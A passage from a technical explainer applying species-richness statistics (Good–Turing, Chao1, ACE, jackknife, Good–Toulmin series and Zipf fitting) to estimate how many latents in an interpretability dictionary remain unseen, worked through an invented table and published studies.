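The estimate is most useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Someone who wants to interpret a dictionary's latents needs examples of each one firing, and processing text costs money. Ayed and colleagues suggest stopping once the expected benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost. If seeing one more latent fire is worth the cost of processing 1,000 tokens, sampling is worth continuing while f1/n is above 0.001. In the invented sample, f1/n is 0.009, well above that threshold. They also allow each discovery to be worth less than the one before, which makes the threshold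 rise over time.

It also helps to know how quickly the rate is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each further draw reduces the missing mass by 2f2/n². On simulated data, this estimate was much less erratic than subtracting one Good–Turing estimate from the next. The formula also works for latents, and for the invented table it gives a drop of one ten-millionth per token. After another 10,000 tokens, the rate should fall from 0.009 to about 0.008, and the researcher should see about 85 new latents. If the actual number is very different, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

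One possible cause is stray firings. If 164 of the 900 singletons fired by mistake, as in the earlier example of latents whose subjects never come up, the rate for genuine first firings is only about 0.0074. Another possible cause is a change in the text, because the estimate assumes that the next tokens come from the same source as the earlier ones. A researcher who switches from news articles to computer code will probably see many more new latents than estimated.

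Even an estimate of zero would not mean that the dictionary is complete, because a feature that has no latent goes undetected no matter how much text is examined.

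## Chao-type lower bounds on the total

Good–Turing estimates how often new latents will turn up but not how many are left. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao, who was counting species, showed that f1 and f2 give a minimum for the number left. On average, at least about f1²/(2f2) kinds remain unseen, whatever their frequencies. Adding this minimum to the number of kinds already seen gives the *Chao1* estimate of the total.

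### Deriving the bound

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation that assumes Poisson sampling. Under this assumption, if a latent fires on a share p of tokens, the number of times it fires in n tokens follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. This is very nearly true for rare latents when tokens are independent. Common latents don't matter here because they almost never fire two or fewer times in a large sample.

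Such a latent fires zero times with probability e^(−np), once with probability np·e^(−np) and twice with probability ½(np)²·e^(−np). Let f0 be the number of latents that can fire but have not yet done so. Adding up the probabilities over all latents that can fire gives the expected counts:

E[f0] = Σ e^(−np)

E[f1] = Σ np·e^(−np)

E[f2] = Σ ½(np)²·e^(−np)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers, a and b:

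(Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² × Σ b².

For each latent, let a be e^(−np/2) and b be np·e^(−np/2). Then Σ ab is E[f1], Σ a² is E[f0], and Σ b² is 2E[f2]. So E[f1]² is at most 2E[f0]E[f2], or

E[f0] ≥ E[f1]² / (2E[f2]).

Nobody knows the expected counts, so Chao replaced them with the observed ones.

The two sides are equal only if b is the same multiple of a for every latent. That multiple is np, so all the latents must be equally frequent. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire once on average in the sample. We should expect 368 of them to stay silent, 368 to fire once and 184 to fire twice, and the formula correctly gives 368²/(2 × 184) = 368 silent latents. If instead half of them fire 0.1 times on average and the other half 1.9 times, about 527 stay silent, but the formula gives only 128. The estimate is too low because the rarer half accounts for 452 of the 527 silent latents but only 45 of the 187 that fire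 once.

The derivation does not require the frequencies to sum to 1 or the latents to fire independently of one another, so it applies to dictionary latents as well as to butterfly species.

Chao, Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from Good–Turing in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*. The missing mass is the number of unseen kinds times their average frequency. In the invented table it is 0.009, and the latents seen once have an average frequency of about 1.1 in 100,000. Unseen latents should be no more frequent than that on average. If they are exactly as frequent, there are 0.009/0.0000111 = 810 of them, and if they are rarer, there are more. This argument also shows that the formula is right under a milder condition, which is that the unseen kinds and the singletons have about the same frequency. The frequencies of the common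 kinds can vary by any amount.

### The minimum for the invented dictionary

With 900 latents seen once and 500 seen twice, the estimated minimum number of latents that can fire but haven't yet is 900²/1,000 = 810. Since 8,000 latents have already fired, at least about 8,810 of the dictionary's 12,000 can fire.

This figure is itself subject to chance. For large samples, Chao and colleagues estimate its variance as

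f2 × [¼(f1/f2)⁴ + (f1/f2)³ + ½(f1/f2)²],

which gives a standard error of 71. An ordinary interval of plus or minus two standard errors can, in small samples, extend below the number of kinds already seen. To avoid this, ecologists treat the estimated number of unseen kinds as log-normal. Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, gives the resulting 95% interval: divide and multiply the 810 by

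R = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance/810²)),

which is 1.19 here. The interval for the total runs from 8,682 to 8,961. It is probably somewhat too narrow, because the variance formula ignores the tendency of latents to fire together.

This interval describes only the uncertainty in the minimum number of latents that can fire. The true number could be far above 8,961, so the lower end of the interval is the useful one.

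That leaves 3,190 latents. Some may be dead, and others too rare for the sample to show. If each of the 3,190 fired once per 100 million tokens, they would add about three singletons to the table and raise the minimum from 810 to about 815, so the table would look almost the same as if they were all dead. To give each latent that rare a 95% chance of firing, a researcher would have to run about 300 million tokens instead of 100,000.

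So the number of latents that can fire is probably between 8,810 and the dictionary's width of 12,000. Neither number bounds N, because latents and features do not match one to one.

### Variants of the bound

Ecologists often record only whether a species was present at a site. For such data they use *Chao2*, in which f1 and f2 are the numbers of species found at exactly one and exactly two of n sites. Colling, in *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to a software package for ecologists, gives the minimum number of unseen species as

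((n − 1)/n) × f1²/(2f2).

The extra factor appears when the derivation uses exact binomial probabilities instead of Poisson ones. A latent either fires on a token or does not, so the invented table is strictly presence–absence data with 100,000 sites. With that many sites the factor is 0.99999, and the two estimates agree.

Counting documents makes more difference. Suppose the 100,000 tokens came from 100 documents, with 1,500 latents firing in exactly one document and 700 in exactly two. Chao2 gives 0.99 × 1,500²/1,400, or about 1,591 unseen latents, for a total of at least 9,591. Colling advises having at least 20 units before trusting such an estimate. Researchers will rarely have that many if each unit is a whole trained dictionary.

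When f2 is zero, the usual formula would divide by zero, so ecologists use f1(f1 − 1)/2 instead. Ten singletons then give a minimum of 45 unseen kinds. If two more kinds had each turned up twice, the usual formula would have given 25, so Colling recommends treating the result as only a soft lower bound.

Another variant, *iChao1*, also uses f3 and f4 to recover part of what Chao1 misses when frequencies are uneven. It adds

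(f3/4f4) × [f1 − f2f3/(2f4)],

or nothing if the bracket is negative. For the invented table this comes to 187, which raises the minimum from 8,810 to about 8,997. Colling suggests collecting more data if the addition exceeds about 10% of the kinds already seen. Here it is 2%.

### ACE and the jackknife

Other estimators aim at the total itself. The *abundance-based coverage estimator*, or ACE, which Chao and Lee developed in 1992, sets aside the kinds seen more than a certain number of times, usually 10, because a sample is unlikely to miss kinds that common. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, set out the calculation for the others. The invented table lists counts only up to 6, so we can use 6 as the cutoff:

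1. The rare group has 2,425 latents, which fired 6,240 times in all.
2. Good–Turing puts the group's missing mass at 900/6,240, or 14%. The sample therefore covers 86% of it.
3. If all the rare latents were equally frequent, there would be 2,425/0.856 = 2,834 of them.
4. They are not equally frequent, and uneven frequencies mean more unseen latents. ACE measures the unevenness by γ², the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the frequencies to their mean. It adds γ² × f1/0.856, which is 195 here.
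5. With the 5,575 common latents, the total is 8,604.

The ACE estimate is below the lower end of the Chao1 interval, so it is probably too low here. It also depends on the cutoff, as Schmitz and Rahmann point out.

In other samples ACE can overestimate the total, because no inequality keeps its average at or below the true value. The formula divides by the coverage of the rare group, which is close to zero when nearly all the rare kinds are singletons. If 95 of 100 sightings in the group are singletons, ACE multiplies the number of rare kinds by 20 before correcting for unevenness.

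Burnham and Overton proposed the *jackknife* for this purpose in 1978. It estimates how many latents are missing from how many more we would miss if we removed one token from the sample. Removing a token loses a latent only if that latent fired on no other token, so the average loss is f1/n latents. The jackknife assumes that the number missing shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the last token reduced that number by f1/n, the number still missing is f1(n − 1)/n, which is practically f1. Adding this to the number of latents observed gives 8,900 for the invented table. A second-order version, which includes a further term in 1/n², adds about 2f1 − f2 to the observed number instead and gives 9,300.

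The first-order jackknife's weak point is its assumption about 1/n. If all kinds are equally frequent and each has turned up λ times on average, the number of singletons is λ times the number of unseen kinds. The jackknife is then right when λ is 1, too low for smaller samples and too high for larger ones. When λ is 2, its estimate of the number of unseen kinds is twice the true number.

Chao1 can overshoot too, though usually by much less, because the inequality holds for expected counts and the estimator uses observed ones. The average of f1²/(2f2) over random samples can be slightly higher than the value the formula gives for the expected counts.

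### False singletons

Because Chao1 squares f1, a small percentage error in the number of singletons produces a percentage error about twice as large in the minimum number of unseen latents. If a third of the 900 singletons in the invented table came from stray firings, correcting for them lowers that minimum from 810 to 600²/1,000 = 360. It also removes 300 latents from the number seen, so the total falls from 8,810 to 8,060. In the milder example from earlier, stray firings accounted for 164 of the singletons and 16 of the latents seen twice, and removing them lowers the minimum to 560.

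Biologists who identify microbes and viruses by their DNA have this problem in an extreme form, since a misread sequence can look like a new species seen once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, proposed discarding f1 and estimating it from the next three counts. They apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality one step further along, which shows that E[f1] is at least about 2E[f2]²/(3E[f3]), and then add an estimate of the shortfall:

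estimated f1 = 2f2²/(3f3) + 2f2 × [f2/(3f3) − f3/(4f4)].

One of their datasets had 9,988 virus sequences from pig faeces that appeared to belong to 8,833 kinds, of which 8,025 were singletons. The formula estimated the true number of singletons at 2,831, which lowered the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 kinds to 10,261. Two earlier methods had estimated 1,990 and 846,113 kinds from the same sample. If the correction is right, 1,990 is impossible because the corrected sample still contains 3,639 kinds.

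For the invented table the formula gives 628 singletons, which would make 272 of the 900 false and lower the Chao1 total to 8,123. But the formula can also underestimate the number of genuine singletons. Corbet caught 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. From the last three counts the formula predicts 98 singletons, but there is no obvious reason to think the other 20 were mistakes. It does worse on Fisher's *log series*, a standard model of species frequencies in which f1, f2, f3 and f4 are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. For that series it gives two-thirds of the true number of singletons even when the data contain no errors. The invented counts are fairly close to that pattern, so the difference of 272 may reflect uneven frequencies as much as stray firings.

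Chiu and Chao's simulations partly support this. They sampled communities of 2,000 species and gave each individual a 10% chance of being misidentified as a new species. Their estimate of the number of singletons was usually close to the true number, but it was too low for small samples from very uneven communities.

The simulations also showed another way to detect errors. As the sample grew, the number of true singletons eventually fell, while the observed number, which included misreadings, kept rising. A researcher could likewise plot f1 against the number of tokens processed. A rising curve would not prove that firings are false, because f1 also rises while many very rare latents remain undetected. A more conclusive test would be to pick a hundred singletons at random, run more text to find the passages on which each fires most strongly, and check whether the original token fits them.

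The correction needs plenty of data. If f2, f3 and f4 are 10, 8 and 1, the formula gives −23 singletons. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, which used the method on insect DNA, had to adjust it for sparse samples to avoid such negative results. Deleting all singletons doesn't solve the problem either, because Chao1 then puts the minimum number of unseen kinds at zero. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that two common DNA programs treat singletons differently. DADA2 removes them automatically and Deblur keeps them, so estimates from the two can differ for that reason alone.

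Even genuine singletons can make estimates unreliable in a small sample. Vipulanandan and colleagues measure this *fragility* by the share of observed kinds that are singletons, which is 11% in the invented table and 91% in the pig sample. They correct both the missing mass and forecasts of how many new kinds the next few draws will show. They move the forecasts towards half of the largest possible number, and with their settings this correction is always slight. In their example of a language model's 15 answers, it changed the forecast for five more answers from 1.000 new meanings to 1.018, while the expected number was 1.029.

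They report that Chao1 and ACE did much worse on this example, with 2.25 and 5.79. But those two estimate the total number of unseen meanings, which was 21, so both estimates were far too low. The same mismatch affects their 360 experiments, which tested forecasts for a further 3% to 10% of draws rather than estimates of the total. Their method beat Chao1, ACE and the jackknife by a wide margin but differed little from formulas designed for short forecasts. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about which estimator is best for the total. The correction also does not address false singletons.

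### Tests on data of known richness

Chiu (2023) tested several estimators on simulated communities of exactly 1,000 species, with 1,000 samples for each setting. These are the average results for three of the seven types of community:

| Species frequencies | Draws | Species seen | Chao1 | First-order jackknife | Chao1 intervals that contain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 | 633 | 1,006 | 1,002 | 94% |
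| All equal | 2,000 | 864 | 1,001 | 1,135 | 94% |
| All equal | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 94% |
| Exponentially distributed | 1,000 | 500 | 755 | 750 | 0% |
| Exponentially distributed | 2,000 | 667 | 832 | 888 | 1% |
| Exponentially distributed | 8,000 | 890 | 948 | 990 | 24% |
| Proportional to 1/rank^0.9 | 1,000 | 389 | 786 | 629 | 31% |
| Proportional to 1/rank^0.9 | 2,000 | 574 | 900 | 862 | 58% |
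| Proportional to 1/rank^0.9 | 8,000 | 923 | 994 | 1,081 | 95% |

Chao1 was always much closer to the true number of species than the observed count was, unless the sample already contained nearly every species. When frequencies were uneven, Chao1 was too low and its intervals often missed the true total. In the 1/rank^0.9 community, the jackknife estimate went from too low to too high as the sample grew, so its accuracy at any one sample size is partly luck.

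Chiu's estimator multiplies Chao1's estimate of unseen species by a factor between 1 and 1.5 that depends on f3. With 1,000 draws from the 1/rank^0.9 community, it averaged 944 species, compared with 786 for Chao1. Across all the settings, its intervals contained the true number 73% to 95% of the time. For the invented table, it gives 1,191 unseen latents, compared with Chao1's 810. Correcting the bias more aggressively can greatly overestimate the total. An estimator that Chao and Bunge published in 2002 averaged 6,701 species in one setting, nearly seven times the true number.

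These communities were easier to estimate than a dictionary in one respect, because even the rarest species in the 1/rank^0.9 community would appear about 1.5 times on average in 8,000 draws, whereas some latents may fire only once in a billion tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) prove that if every kind has a frequency of at least 1/k and n is at least k, Chao1's worst-case mean squared error is smaller than that of counting the kinds seen by a factor of at least about (n/k)⁴. The advantage disappears when n is far below k. Nobody knows such a minimum frequency for latents.

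Schmitz and Rahmann compared 20 methods on nine kinds of simulated population, each with 10,000 species and 100,000 individuals. Chao1, ACE and Chiu's estimator were among the most accurate of the methods that don't require the population's size. They greatly underestimated the number of species when the sample held only 1% to 5% of the population or the species frequencies were very uneven. More complex methods often gave estimates that were far too high or far too low.

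For one population, a mixture of two groups of species, Chao1 and ACE overestimated the number of species once the sample exceeded 40% of all individuals. A likely reason is that Chao1's derivation assumes that sampling does not deplete the population, but a sample this large does. This is not a concern with text. It matters more here that Schmitz and Rahmann left out data in which one draw can show several kinds, just as one token can activate several latents.

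*Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* tested several estimators on insect groups whose species were already known. The estimates became reasonably robust only once the sample contained 50% to 60% of the species. At 50%, the worst estimates were off by a factor of about 1.9, though the average was considerably better. The invented sample meets this threshold for latents, because the 8,000 seen are at least two-thirds of those that can fire. Nobody can check this for features, because nobody knows what share of them have a latent.

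## Predicting what a larger sample would reveal

Chao's formula gives a minimum for the number of latents still unseen. Someone who plans to process more text may instead want to know how many new latents a given amount of extra text will reveal. Corbet asked the same question about his butterflies. This is easier to estimate than the total, because latents too rare to fire in the extra text make no difference. If the extra sample is no larger than the original, a simple formula works for any set of frequencies. Beyond that size, predictions from any formula soon become unreliable.

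### The alternating series

Fisher answered Corbet in 1943 by assuming that the species' frequencies followed a particular curve. In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin found an answer that needs no such assumption. Let t be the size of the extra sample divided by n, the size of the original, so that t = 1 means as much data again. As in the derivation of Chao's bound, a latent stays silent in the first n tokens with probability e^(−np). It fires at least once in the next tn with probability 1 − e^(−tnp). The expected number of new latents is therefore the sum, over all latents, of

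e^(−np) × (1 − e^(−tnp)).

The bracket equals the power series

tnp − (tnp)²/2 + (tnp)³/6 − …

Multiplying by e^(−np) turns the first term into t times the probability that the latent fires exactly once in the original sample. The second becomes t² times the probability that it fires exactly twice, and so on. Summed over all latents, these probabilities are the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and the rest, so

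new latents ≈ t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + …

Two more years of trapping would double Corbet's sample, so t is 1. The numbers of species he caught once, twice, and so on up to 15 times then give an estimate of 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species.

In the invented table, 50,000 more tokens give t = 0.5. The first six terms, 450 − 125 + 44 − 17 + 7 − 3, sum to about 356 new latents, and the remaining terms would change this by about 1. When t is very small, only the first term matters, which is the Good–Turing rate multiplied by the number of extra tokens.

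With 200,000 further tokens, t is 2 and the terms grow instead of shrinking: 1,800, 2,000, 2,800, 4,320, 7,040, 11,840. Stopping after each term in turn gives predictions of 1,800, −200, 2,600, −1,720, 5,320 and −6,520. The series would still be right on average over many samples, but the result from any single sample is useless. A latent that has fired 20 times subtracts about 1 million from the prediction and one that has fired 21 times adds about 2 million, even though the difference between 20 and 21 firings is only chance.

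### Accuracy for small extrapolations

Eriksson proves that for t up to 1, the alternating series has a worst-case mean squared error at most 1 + t times the lowest that any method could achieve. If two expeditions visit places with no species in common, their separate predictions should add up to the prediction from their pooled data. Only formulas that multiply each of the counts f1, f2, f3, … by a fixed weight have this property. Among those whose weights may depend on t but not on n, every formula except the alternating series has a worst-case error that grows as fast as the error from always predicting zero.

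Eriksson also shows how to build prediction intervals for the series, which was an open problem. The estimated variance is the predicted number of new kinds plus

t²·f1 + t⁴·f2 + t⁶·f3 + …

For 50,000 further tokens, the variance is 263 + 356 = 619. The first term accounts for chance in the original sample, and the second, which equals the predicted number, accounts for chance in the extra sample. The 95% interval is therefore 356 plus or minus 49.

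The proof requires that each draw show only one kind. The interval would still be about right if latents fired independently, but they don't. For a dictionary that keeps the 50 largest activations on each token, Eriksson's worst-case bound allows a typical error of 544, which is more than the prediction. The actual error is probably much smaller. A researcher can check by predicting the last third of the existing sample from the first two-thirds, which is also an extrapolation with t = 0.5.

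### Shakespeare's vocabulary

The best-known use of the series is in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976), which estimates how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct if "girl" and "girls" count separately. He used 14,376 of these exactly once and 4,343 exactly twice.

The series predicts that an equal amount of new Shakespeare would contain 11,430 words that don't appear in the known works. Efron and Thisted give a standard error of 178, which covers only the error in the expected number. Eriksson's formula also allows for chance in the new works and gives 207. The prediction assumes that the new works resemble the old ones, so Efron and Thisted would not expect it to hold for a collection of business letters.

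Fisher's method gives almost the same answer. It assumes that word frequencies follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, and fits the curve to the observed counts. The fitted curve implies 4,305 words used twice and 2,281 used three times, close to the actual 4,343 and 2,292. It predicts that an equal amount of new text would contain 11,483 new words.

For ten times as much new text, Fisher's method predicts 57,704 new words. The plain series is useless at t = 10, so Efron and Thisted used a method of Euler's that Good and Toulmin had recommended. This method stops the series at many different points and takes a weighted average of the results. They got 45,188 with a standard error of 3,994 using up to nine terms, and 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566 using up to 19. The nine-term estimate is much more stable but may be badly biased. For some sets of word frequencies,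 it would on average be too low by 4.24 times the number of words seen, or about 134,000.

Fisher's curve fits the data closely, but that does not make its prediction for t = 10 trustworthy. The curve implies that the number of new words would grow without limit as Shakespeare wrote more. Efron and Thisted wrote, "The data agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail".

They therefore looked for a lower bound. On average, a weighted sum of the counts does not exceed the number of new words if no word, however rare or common, contributes more to the sum than its chance of appearing in the new text. Efron and Thisted adjusted the nine-term formula to meet this condition. The adjusted formula gave lower bounds of 38,015 new words for t = 10 and 42,411 for t = 120. Subtracting one standard error leaves 34,618 and 36,977, and they concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words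 that he did not use.

Chao1 uses only f1 and f2 and gives a minimum of about 23,800 for the same data. Efron and Thisted's bound is higher because it also uses the counts of words that appear three to nine times, which contain further information about how uneven the frequencies are. Its standard error is larger, at several thousand words compared with about 560 for Chao1. Efron and Thisted gave no upper bound, since Shakespeare could have known any number of words too rare to appear in his works.

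### Smoothing the series

Forty years later, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explained why averaging helps and improved the method. Stopping the series after a fixed number of terms doesn't work for t above 1, because the last term outweighs the others if most kinds appear about that many times. But stopping one term later usually produces an error in the opposite direction, so averaging over several stopping points cancels much of the error.

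One way to choose the stopping point at random is to toss a biased coin k times and keep as many terms as there are heads. Averaging over the tosses multiplies the i-th term by the probability of getting at least i heads. If the coin lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t), the result is the formula that Efron and Thisted used. Orlitsky and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a probability of 2/(2 + t), with k equal to half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up.

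For the invented table with t = 2, the coin is fair and k is 6:

| Term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 1,800 | −2,000 | 2,800 | −4,320 | 7,040 | −11,840 |
| Weight | 98% | 89% | 66% | 34% | 11% | 2% |
| With smoothing | 1,772 | −1,781 | 1,838 | −1,485 | 770 | −185 |

The smoothed terms add up to about 930 new latents. Using five tosses instead of six gives almost the same number, and Efron and Thisted's coin with six tosses gives 916. If latents fired independently, the 95% interval would be roughly 930 plus or minus 350, not allowing for bias. The prediction is above Chao1's minimum of 810 unseen latents, which suggests more than 810 remain, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

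Orlitsky and colleagues tested the method on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. A random fifth of the text was enough to estimate the number of distinct words accurately, an extrapolation of t = 4. Using the opening of the play instead gave similar results. The smoothed formula also beat ACE, the jackknife and an older estimator by Chao and Lee on *Hamlet*, on bacteria from human skin and on American surnames.

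### The limit at log n

Orlitsky and colleagues measure error relative to nt, the most new kinds that nt further draws could reveal if each shows one kind. The smoothed formula's mean squared error on this scale is at most about n^(−1/t). For a fixed t, this bound shrinks as the sample grows, but very slowly when t is large. Reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data when t = 2 and 10 billion times as much when t = 10.

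They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better, because the error can shrink to zero only if t grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. The proof uses an earlier limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the total number of kinds, even if they know the minimum frequency of any kind. Someone who could predict far enough ahead could beat that limit by adding the prediction to the number of kinds already seen.

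The theorem leaves some constants unspecified, so log n is not an exact cutoff. As a rough guide, for large samples the smoothed formula keeps the relative mean squared error below 0.1 if t is less than about 0.8 times the natural logarithm of n. This limit on t is about 9 for 100,000 draws and 18 for 10 billion. An error of 0.1 is not a demanding standard, because always guessing nt/2 gives an error of at most 0.25.

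For dictionaries the standard is even weaker, because new latents are rare. The invented sample should reveal about 930 new latents in the next 200,000 tokens, so a prediction of zero would be wrong by only 0.5% of nt. A guarantee that limits error as a fraction of nt therefore doesn't make a prediction useful, and t = 9 is probably optimistic for latents.

### A newer estimator for larger samples

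For t above 1, Eriksson proposes choosing the weights for f1, f2, f3, … by computer. For any set of weights, one can calculate limits on the bias and variance that hold for every set of frequencies, and the program looks for the weights that minimise the variance limit plus the square of the bias limit. With the best weights, the worst-case mean squared error is at most six times the lowest that any weighted sum of the counts could achieve. If the search misses the best weights, the calculated limits still hold for the weights it finds.

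Eriksson then checked how often 95% prediction intervals contained the true number of new kinds, starting from samples of about 1,000 draws. The intervals ignored any bias in the estimators. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Source of the draws | Eriksson's weights, t = 2 | Smoothed series, t = 2 | Eriksson's weights, t = 5 | Smoothed series, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Hamlet* | 94.7 | 86.4 | 95.5 | 14.7 |
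| American surnames | 95.3 | 48.1 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 kinds, frequency proportional to 1/rank | 95.5 | 76.7 | 94.9 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 equally frequent kinds | 94.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 9.5 |

The smoothed series did badly here because its bias was large compared with the width of its intervals, though its predictions could still have been fairly close. Eriksson compared the size of the errors on five datasets, including *Hamlet*, butterfly records and fragments of a genome, and found that the new estimator did well but no method was always best. The smoothed series had smaller errors when almost nothing was left to discover.

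One of the five datasets contained social network messages. Methods that predicted well after Eriksson shuffled the messages did not necessarily predict well in the original order, probably because later messages differed from earlier ones. For a dictionary, drawing documents at random from the whole collection is therefore safer than processing one source at a time.

Predicting beyond log n requires an assumption about the frequencies of rare kinds. Eriksson assumes that they follow a power law, in which case the number of new kinds is about

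S × [(1 + t)^(f1/S) − 1],

where S is the number already seen. Corbet had noticed that f1/S seemed to stay constant as his collection grew. For the invented table f1/S is 900/8,000, or about 0.11. With t = 2 the formula gives about 1,050 new latents, not far from the smoothed series. With t = 100 it gives about 5,450, although only 4,000 latents are silent. A power law can't continue indefinitely in a dictionary of fixed width.

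### How many theorems a language model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) is the closest use of these methods on language models. Li, Xin and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up. They also asked each model 3,000 times to list 50 diseases and checked the answers against a medical database.

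To estimate the unseen items, they used Efron and Thisted's form of smoothing with t = 100. They chose k from 6, 8 and 10 according to which value best predicted answers they had held back. They added the predicted number of new items to the number seen and treated the sum as the model's total knowledge. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
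|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| LLaMA V3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than the newer ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since ChatGPT-4o learned from more text.

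When they hid half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the answers, their predictions closely matched the hidden data. But this tests t only up to 3. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorems requested from each model, is about 13, so t = 100 is far beyond the range in which predictions are reliable for all frequencies.

Treating the result as a total also assumes that a sample 101 times as large would contain practically everything the model knows. Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. However, with a fixed k the formula levels off for any data. As t increases, the prediction approaches

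k·f1 − C(k, 2)·f2 + C(k, 3)·f3 − …,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k. This is the jackknife of order k, whose first two versions add f1 and 2f1 − f2 to the number seen. For the invented table, it gives 1,730 unseen latents with k = 4, 1,870 with k = 5 and 1,985 with k = 6. The levelling off is therefore no evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

In another of their experiments, k largely determined the result. Li and colleagues had the models answer 340 biomedical questions and counted the subject keywords attached to the questions each model answered correctly. If every keyword had appeared only once, the formula would have multiplied the number seen by 6.8 for k = 6, 8.7 for k = 8 and 10.5 for k = 10. The estimated totals were 6.7 and 6.8 times the number seen for the two models with k = 6, between 7.4 and 8.6 times for the six with k = 8, and 10.5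 times for the one with k = 10.

The totals also depend on the prompt. Clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem in all 30,000 lists and produced only 100 different theorems. The estimated total of 515 for this model probably reflects how repetitive its lists were more than how many theorems it could recognise or explain.

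Li and colleagues count answers, not features inside the network. A model may use many features to name one theorem, and it has many others, such as those for errors in computer code, that no list of theorems would reveal.

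## Fitting Zipf's law to firing frequencies

Predicting far beyond the sample and estimating how many features have no latent both require an assumption about how often the rare latents fire. A researcher can fit a smooth curve to the frequencies of the latents that fire often enough to measure, then extend it to the rest.

The usual choice of curve is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The general form is

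p(r) = C × r^(−s),

where r is a word's rank by frequency, C is the frequency at rank 1, and s is the *Zipf exponent*, which is close to 1 for words.

### The rank-frequency plot

To see whether latents follow the law, we sort them from most to least frequent and plot each one's firing frequency against its rank, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log p(r) = log C − s × log r,

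which is a straight line with slope −s. If s is 1, a latent ranked ten times lower fires a tenth as often. If s is 0.5, it fires about a third as often, so the list contains many more fairly common latents.

The law can also describe how many latents have each frequency. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) shows that if frequencies fall as r^(−s), the number of latents with frequency close to p is proportional to p^(−β), where β = 1 + 1/s. Many papers report β instead of s, and the two are easy to confuse. A β of 2.5 corresponds to an s of 0.67. All exponents below are values of s.

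### Why regression on ranks misleads

The easiest way to estimate s is to fit a straight line to the plot by ordinary regression. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested this on 10,000 artificial values for which the true s was 0.67. Regression on a histogram gave 2 or more. Regression on the rank-frequency plot was much more accurate, giving 0.67 for continuous data and 0.64 for whole numbers. But for whole numbers the error was over ten times the regression's standard error, so a researcher would have had no warning of it.

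Zipf's law is harder to fit to latents, because we estimate each latent's frequency from a count and then use the same count to assign its rank. A latent that fires unusually often by chance gets both a higher frequency and a better rank. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally frequent latents fire once each on average. Sorted by count, the 632 that fired form a falling curve, from five or six firings down to one. A line from the first point to the last has a slope of about −0.26, although the true slope is zero.

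The silent latents cause a second problem. They can't be plotted because zero has no logarithm, so the latents near the bottom get better ranks than they should. In *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, Pilgrim and Hills (2020) describe how the points usually bunch up above the true line and then fall sharply at the end. A small sample can therefore produce this fall even if the true frequencies continue along the line.

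Regression also gives every latent equal weight. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, those ranked after the first 1,000 take up less than a third of the logarithmic rank axis but make up 94% of the points, so they largely determine the slope even though their frequencies are the least certain.

A good fit is weak evidence that firing frequencies follow Zipf's law. Researchers often report R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, but Clauset and colleagues point out that R² is also high for many curves that are not power laws. Sorting the features from most to least frequent contributes to this, because the frequencies can then never rise with rank.

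### Maximum likelihood with a tested cut-off

The standard alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, found it far more robust than fitting lines on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues combine it with a cut-off, because most real data follow a power law only above some minimum value. For latents, their method has four steps:

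1. Choose a cut-off k_min and keep only the m latents that fired at least that often.
2. Estimate s from their counts k₁, k₂, …, k_m. Clauset and colleagues give a formula for β, which in terms of s becomes a simple average: s ≈ (1/m) × Σ ln(k_i / (k_min − ½)). The standard error is about s/√m.
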